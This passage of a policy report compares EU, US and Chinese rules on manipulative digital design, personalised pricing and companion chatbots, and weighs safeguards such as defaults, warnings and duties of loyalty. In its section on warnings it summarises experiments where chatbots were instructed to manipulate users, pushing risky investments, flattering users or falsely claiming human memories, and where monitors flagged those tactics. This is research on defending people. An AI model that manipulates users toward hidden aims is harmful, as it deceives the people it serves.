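This approach comes closest to matching how a video app steers people. The Commission only has to show that the company assessed or reduced a known risk badly, not that a particular clip deceived a particular viewer. But the approach covers only the largest platforms and gives individual viewers no decision on what happened to them.

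### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the national governments have yet to take positions on it and can change any of it. The rules would apply only 12 months after the final text enters into force.

The proposal would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which each country writes into its own law, with a regulation that applies directly throughout the EU. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives enforcement as the main reason, since the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. The Commission could then fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for EU-wide infringements. In cross-border cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. For a company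 that earns €100 billion worldwide and €10 billion in those countries, the maximum fines would be €6 billion and at least €400 million, respectively.

Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Its wording is close to that of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but it would cover every business with a website or app, including the bookmaker. A blacklist would prohibit some designs in all circumstances. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported ten of them shortly before publication, and The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives the example of a false claim that a product has almost sold out. The Commission could add to the list without a new law.

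Article 12 would ban adverts that use profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor, or if the profile uses sensitive data such as health information. RTM argues that his betting records revealed an addiction and were therefore health data. If courts agreed, Article 12 could stop the bookmaker from using the records to choose adverts. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with the same certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable.

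Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out whether somebody is vulnerable. This avoids forcing every shop to investigate its customers' health and finances, but it also lets a company stay within the rules by not checking. A company that already holds detailed records on its customers should arguably face a stricter rule, because it could check without collecting anything new.

The Commission's impact assessment had preferred a ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities in general, but Article 12 of the proposal doesn't contain one. A skin cream advert shown to an adult when their posts suggest they feel low would have been an obvious target for such a ban. Under the proposal, a regulator would have to show that the profile used health data, or rely on the general rules against unfair practices.

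Those general rules would improve in two ways. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that continuing to use a service would count as a consumer decision, so a feed that manipulates people into staying could be unfair even if they buy nothing. The rules could also recognise vulnerability that arises from personal circumstances, not just from age or disability, which would fit a compulsive gambler's case better than the AI Act's closed list.

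The proposal would let users switch off addictive features and would ban loot boxes (paid prize draws in video games) for minors, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that such measures still leave the work to users. The evidence on defaults supports this objection, and people who find it hardest to stop scrolling are probably not the most likely to look for the switch.

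The Computer & Communications Industry Association, by contrast, complains that the proposed Digital Fairness Act duplicates existing law despite the Commission's promise to cut red tape (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). Apple, Google and TikTok had made the same argument during the public consultation, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They have a point about large platforms, since the Commission has already used the Digital Services Act against TikTok's design. But the Digital Services Act's duties to reduce risk don't apply to smaller apps, games and bookmakers, and its Article 25 has exceptions. The European consumer organisation BEUC supports the proposal in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026).

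### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on data protection or manipulation. The FTC, the consumer regulator, can act against practices that are deceptive or unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The bookmaker's emails would be hard to attack on these grounds, because they contained no false statements and the company would say that the customer could have unsubscribed.

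The FTC has done much better against deceptive interfaces. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million over button layouts that led players to buy things by accident. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. According to the FTC, cancelling took people through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, which an investigator can count, and Amazon staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. The FTC also tried to write a general rule that cancelling must be as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025.

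Juries have gone further than the regulator. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in how they designed their services, and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them compulsively since childhood. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about children's safety. Both companies said they would appeal.

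Federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post, so the young woman's lawyers attacked features such as infinite scroll and autoplay rather than any particular video. They also had the companies' internal documents, which American litigants can demand before trial. The verdict binds no other court, but the case was a test for thousands of similar claims. The Ashton family's claim in England was difficult for a different reason, because much of it depended on what the operator knew about one customer.

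States have also written rules for companion chatbots. Since November 2025 New York has required operators to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A California law in force since January 2026 has similar rules, and lets people sue if a breach injures them. An earlier version of the California bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people talking, but legislators removed that provision. The final law deals mainly with deception and emergencies rather than the ordinary incentive to prolong a conversation.

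New York also requires a notice beside many personalised prices: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Customers still can't tell from it whether they are being charged more or less than other people. "Sponsored" labels barely changed which books people chose in the experiment, so there is little reason to expect this notice to change much either.

New York may have chosen a label partly because labels are easier to defend in court. The First Amendment protects speech from government restrictions, and companies argue that it covers feeds, adverts and chatbots. In October 2025 a federal judge rejected retailers' First Amendment challenge to the price notice, treating the notice as a factual disclosure. Courts apply a harder test to restrictions on what a program may show people. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform is expressing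 itself when it selects and orders posts by its own standards. The Court left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to what users do, such as those that maximise viewing time. In 2025 a federal appeals court allowed most of a California law on addictive feeds for minors to stand.

### China

On paper, China has the most direct rules. Since March 2022, it has forbidden providers of recommendation algorithms to use models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Providers must let people switch off personalised recommendations, and may not use people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The rule on addiction fits RTM's complaint more closely than anything in British law, although mainland China bans online gambling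 anyway.

The regulator has since extended this approach to AI that imitates a human personality. Its December 2025 draft barred providers from designing systems with the goal of replacing people's social lives or fostering dependence, and required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Final rules took effect in July 2026.

The rules on recommendation algorithms limit how companies steer people, but they also require providers to promote "mainstream values", and so to steer people for the state. They place no limit on officials who pose as ordinary citizens online, as the propaganda workers in Zhanggong did. A user in China may therefore have a better remedy against a shop's pricing algorithm than against the government's influence online.

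### Why manipulation is harder to regulate than surveillance

If RTM received two emails a day from late July 2017 to the end of 2018, he received about 1,000. In a surveillance case, a court can cancel the warrant, but no single email caused RTM's losses, and each one was probably lawful advertising. The lawyers argued about tick-boxes because the clicks were the only definite events. A court would have had to look at the whole pattern of emails to judge their influence, and consent law gave it no reason to.

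The harm may also be too small for any one person to pursue. The impact assessment for the Digital Fairness Act estimates that the new rules could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including wasted time. Spread over about 450 million people, that is roughly €30 each, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Amazon's settlement set aside $1.5 billion for about 35 million customers, or about $43 each, which they would probably not have recovered without the FTC. Under the AI Act, the harm to the individual must be significant, so a practice that costs ten million people €2 each could escape the ban even though it takes €20 million in total. The UK Supreme Court is due to decide whether modest distress from a data breach deserves compensation, and lawyers think the case could revive mass claims, according to Law360's *Justices To Test Damages Threshold In Data Privacy Claims*.

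When the harm is large, as it was for RTM, the difficulty is proving what caused it. The best evidence would be a holdout group of similar customers who received no emails, and only the company could have created one. Companies also hold most of the other evidence, such as the designs they rejected and the customers a program learned to target. Outside researchers have a legal right to internal data only from the largest platforms. Surveillance can be just as secret, but a police force has to explain to somebody why it put a person's face on a list. A company may never have recorded why a program chose a particular email.

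Consumer law usually asks how a practice would affect an average consumer, who is reasonably careful and well informed. That test works for a misleading poster, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it may not help when an AI system writes a highly personalised message to manipulate one individual. The average recipient of a free bet deletes the email, so if the offer moved only people with a gambling problem, as in the earlier example, a court that looked at the average consumer would find nothing wrong. EU law already lets a court consider the average member of a vulnerable group that a company could foresee affecting, and the Digital Fairness Act would widen the idea of vulnerability. But somebody still has to identify the group, and a program that targets people by their behaviour may never have labelled it.

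Finally, consumer law binds traders. A government that uses a public-service app to push residents towards a policy sells them nothing, so neither the present directive nor the Digital Fairness Act would apply. Data protection law does cover public bodies, as do the AI Act's bans, except in defence and national security. Since October 2025, EU rules have also required labels on political adverts and explicit consent before a campaign uses people's personal data to target them online. But most of these laws would not restrict a ministry that used a chatbot to write one-sided messages and sent the same ones to everybody without collecting any data.

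## Choosing safeguards that fit the problem

Rules about personal data can't stop a ministry that steers people without collecting any. Other safeguards also fail when they are designed to limit watching but applied to steering, or the other way round. Helbing's *Machine Intelligence*, an essay from about 2016, proposed one list of remedies for both mass surveillance and "big nudging", including parliamentary control, anonymous data and a right to opt out, at least from scoring and big nudging. Parliamentary control could limit both. Anonymous data mostly helps against surveillance, and a right to opt out can't extend to police searches of burglary suspects.

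| Safeguard | Helps against | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting less data | Surveillance, and steering a little | Officials can't search records that don't exist, but a program can still learn from what someone does now |
| Encryption | Surveillance | It hides a message from everyone between sender and recipient, but a feed or chatbot is itself the recipient |
| Warrants | Surveillance | Somebody independent must approve a search, but nobody applies for a warrant to rank posts |
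| Consent | Neither, as most banners work now | Police don't ask suspects for consent, and many people close the banner without choosing |
| Disclosure | Both, within limits | Published contracts let people challenge surveillance; notices to users help only if they are specific and timely |
| Off switches | Steering, for those who use them | Most people leave settings alone |
| Safer defaults | Both | They protect people who never open the settings, and a default of no tracking leaves less data for police to buy |
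| Choice of ranking system | Steering | A different program can pursue a different goal, but the platform may still record every view |
| Duty of loyalty to users | Mainly steering | A company may not use what it knows against its users, but it must still obey court orders |
| Independent testing before release | Both, partly | Tests can find errors in face matching or harm from a feed, but miss what a program learns later |
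| Bans | Both | They don't rely on users to protect themselves, but cover only the practices they name |

### Steering someone without a name

Suppose an online shop has no customer accounts and deletes each visitor's record when they leave. From anonymous totals, it knows that 100 of every 1,000 visitors are impulsive and click on 60% of offers with a countdown, while the other 900 click on 20%.

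| After the visitor has clicked on | Impulsive visitors left | Other visitors left | Chance that the visitor is impulsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One countdown offer | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Two in a row | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| Three in a row | About 22 | About 7 | 75% |

After three clicks, an online shop can start showing a visitor expensive products with countdown timers. The shop doesn't know the visitor's name, so it can't give it to the police, and encryption would hide the clicks from outsiders but not from the shop. Deleting the record of clicks helps a little, because the shop has to start again at the next visit.

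A chatbot can also steer people without a personal profile of them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money. The chatbot had no personal profiles, but it had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing people towards risky investments. People in the group without any protection sent it seven to ten messages and moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief it was promoting.

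A safeguard against behavioural steering may not protect against surveillance. Someone who switches to a chronological feed gets different posts, but the platform can still record what they read and hand it over under a court order. Changing the feed also won't stop immigration officers from buying a person's location data. Restricting apps' access to location and resetting or deleting the phone's advertising ID can reduce that risk.

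### Warnings and alerts

The experiments in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* used real political adverts from Facebook in Britain. Each participant rated 15 adverts on a five-point scale. Five did not match the participant's openness to new experience, five matched it, and five matched it and came with a pop-up. In the later two studies, the pop-up warned that the advert "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

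| Participants | Unmatched adverts | Matched adverts | Matched adverts with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

The warnings removed between about a tenth and two-fifths of the advantage, and the reduction was distinguishable from chance only in the last study. The psychologists who ran the experiments consider the warnings' effect practically zero. That is a little harsh, because they counted any change below 0.126 points as negligible, and matching the adverts had added only about 0.15 to 0.2 points. Still, most of the advantage remained, and the psychologists suggest that some people may have taken the warning as confirmation that the advert suited them.

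Alerts did better in conversations. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) asked 150 Americans to use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The researchers instructed the chatbot to use a trick at ten fixed points, such as flattering the user, favouring one brand or claiming to have human memories. In some groups, a second program read each exchange, and when it suspected a trick, a cartoon dog barked, named the trick and asked a question about it. Other groups only read a briefing about the tricks beforehand.

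| Group (30 people each) | How often people followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and an exercise in writing a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Alerts that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alerts that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable alerts led to significantly different results from no help, and the differences between the four kinds of help could be due to chance. In the clearest example, people chose between two hotels while the chatbot praised the one with lower ratings and a higher price. Half the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable alerts.

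The alerts did not make people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, and 80% flagged none of the tricks. People may have become warier of the chatbot's suggestions, which could also put them off good advice. The measure of following suggestions doesn't capture that effect. In the group with dismissable alerts, each person saw about 13 alerts, about four of them at points where the researchers had planned no trick.

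Smith and colleagues found a larger effect. Half their participants saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply, and each manipulative reply from then on carried a tag. They could open the reply to see which phrase was manipulative, how it worked and what hidden aim it served. These people moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, 78% less than the others. Yet 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and they challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than one message in twenty. Smith and colleagues worry that such a tool could become a "protective honeypot", which reassures people enough to keep them talking to a manipulative chatbot.

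The tags were also unrealistically accurate because the software took them from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and a language model hardly agreed with either. A real tool would therefore miss tactics and raise false alarms, which could make people distrust an honest chatbot.

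The conversation alerts may have worked better than the advert warnings because they named the trick just as people were deciding, and Smith's tool also revealed the chatbot's aim. The advert warning revealed only that the style suited the reader, and the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment only that the books were promoted. No experiment has compared these messages directly, and the advert studies measured ratings instead of choices. If this explanation is right, a regulator would do more good by requiring companies to disclose what they have instructed a chatbot to promote than by requiring a general notice that content is personalised. Disclosing instructions would not reveal aims that a model picked up in training.

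### Banners, defaults and feeds

The effect of a consent banner depends heavily on how the website treats people who make no choice. *Senseful Consense* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 68% of visitors ignored or closed the cookie banner, 25.4% accepted everything, 5.3% rejected everything and 0.4% opened the settings. A website that treats a closed or ignored banner as consent can track about 93% of visitors, compared with about 25% if it treats it as refusal.

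In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) had American volunteers install a browser extension that showed them randomly chosen cookie banners on thousands of websites and carried out their choices where it could. With a neutral design, people accepted all cookies 61% of the time in ordinary browsing. Hiding the reject button behind an extra click cut rejections by 9.4% in ordinary browsing and by 17.8% on websites volunteers were asked to visit. Colours and button order mattered much less. Regulators should therefore deal with hidden reject buttons before grey ones, although visual tricks are common. *Senseful Consense* cites a study of the 500 top German websites, in which 86% of those with a reject button used such tricks to favour acceptance.

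About half the participants (52.2%) believed that closing a banner rejects cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. At 7.34 seconds per banner and 53 websites a week, a person would also spend about six and a half minutes a week on banners, which the economists value at roughly $4.

One study estimates that banning manipulative designs, while still counting a closed banner as consent, would be worth $0.60 a week to each user, compared with about $4.50 for a single browser setting that applies to every website. Farronato and colleagues (2026) later found a smaller advantage for browser controls, estimating that they improve welfare 150% more than a ban on manipulative designs. The first study's preference for counting a closed banner as consent is more doubtful, because its calculation leaves out what one person's data reveals about other people.

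Defaults also matter for feeds because their influence can persist after users change them, as it did when X users switched off the algorithmic feed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) is consistent with this. In its model, a chronological feed reduces engagement and spreads it more evenly, but only among accounts that users already follow. An off switch can therefore come too late to undo the default's influence, and the setting that new users start with probably matters more.

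The social network Bluesky lets people choose feeds that outsiders build. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one that recommends academic papers. The feed's designers can randomly assign users to different ranking programs and record what the other programs would have shown, without the platform's help. Letting people choose their feeds makes steering easier to test and to escape, but outside feeds still have to attract users.

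### Who should do the work

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would give users off switches for features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for daily use. This leaves the work to users, as Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights objects. The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it could disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Yet among the people who supported EU action on addictive design in its consultation, 58% wanted users to opt in. Because respondents chose to take part, this is weak evidence of what the wider public wants.

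She also fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies make the controls tedious and then blame the law. Sibony and colleagues list an article that would ban interface designs that undermine compliance with the new rules, so a company could not legally bury the switch. But a company could still comply by offering a clear switch that few people use, and might then argue that anyone who left autoplay on had chosen it. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the law to make clear that providing a switch is no defence for manipulation.

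The argument that people should keep the choice is a good one against banning autoplay, but a weak one against turning it off by default. Many people enjoy personalised feeds, and most accepted cookies even when rejecting them was just as easy. A regulator that removed autoplay altogether would be imposing its own view of how adults should spend an evening. If autoplay were off by default, people who want it could still switch it on in a few seconds. The present proposal instead leaves that effort to people who are having trouble stopping.

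The browser experiment suggests that letting people choose once for all their apps, perhaps when they set up a phone, could reduce the burden on both groups. This would give phone and browser makers more power, and some of them also sell advertising, so the regulator would have to check that their own apps followed the setting.

### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would put the burden on the company instead. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin compares platforms to doctors and lawyers, who know a great deal about their clients and may not use that knowledge against them. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, also legal scholars, propose barring companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them.

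Such a duty would apply regardless of what the user had clicked. A bookmaker that sent free bets to someone whose records showed compulsive gambling could breach it even if that person had ticked every consent box. It could also cover a shop that profits from an unnamed visitor's impulsiveness.

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a doctor is paid to treat the patient, while a platform is paid by advertisers to hold the user's attention, and its directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders. A platform could hardly be loyal to its users without changing its business. Supporters may answer that the duty is meant to bring about that change, but "best interests" is still vague. Someone who watches videos for three hours may be wasting an evening or enjoying it, and courts would take years to learn to tell the two apart. The duty is probably most useful as a fallback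 for practices that aren't on any blacklist, especially when a company's own records show that it knew about the harm.

### When protections conflict

A rule that protects only children requires companies to check the ages of adults too. An app might ask for an identity document or estimate age from a face photograph, and either method creates records that thieves and governments may want. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal against decisions about their age.

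According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Digital Fairness Act would leave age checks to another proposal, the EU KIDS Act. Where a check is unavoidable, a separate service can confirm that somebody is over 18 without giving the website their name. That service should also be unable to record which website asked, or it would hold a list of everybody's visits. For features such as autoplay, a safer default for everyone removes the need to check age, but it can't replace a check where the law bars children, as with gambling.

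Monitoring chats for manipulation means reading them. The AI Watchdog prototype sent every exchange to a program on the researchers' server. They cite a survey in which 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. If such a service kept logs, it would create a second copy that police could demand. The researchers chose a model that anyone can download, so that a later version could run on the user's own device, but this one is too large for an ordinary phone. The advert warning has a similar problem, because the software needs a profile of someone's personality to recognise adverts that match it.

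Regulators can avoid much of this by examining the company instead of its users. They can use test accounts and demand to see the instructions the company gave its chatbot. Where a company needs personal records to protect people, as a bookmaker does to spot compulsive gamblers, the law should stop its marketing staff from using those records.

### An order of steps for a small regulator

1. Sort each use of the data into watching or steering. This determines which safeguards in the table are worth considering.
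2. Check what staff can see for themselves. At ten minutes each, one person could look for a reject button on all 624 gambling sites licensed in Britain in about three weeks. For a police system, ask for the legal basis, the authorisation and any contracts for bought data. Blacklists help here because, as Domínguez de Olazábal points out, regulators don't have to prove unfairness case by case.
3. Change the default before adding a notice. Ask what happens to someone who does nothing, and make that outcome the safer one.
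4. Make the operator supply the evidence, including its own tests and any instructions to promote something.
5. Spend money on new experiments only where the answer is still unclear and the possible harm is serious. Start with the people most likely to suffer it.
6. Before ordering an age check or a monitoring tool, list the data it would create and who could demand them. Look for a safeguard that needs less.
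7. Test the remedy too. Have the operator introduce it for a random half of users first, and compare what the two halves do after three months. If hardly anyone has used a new off switch, go back to the default.
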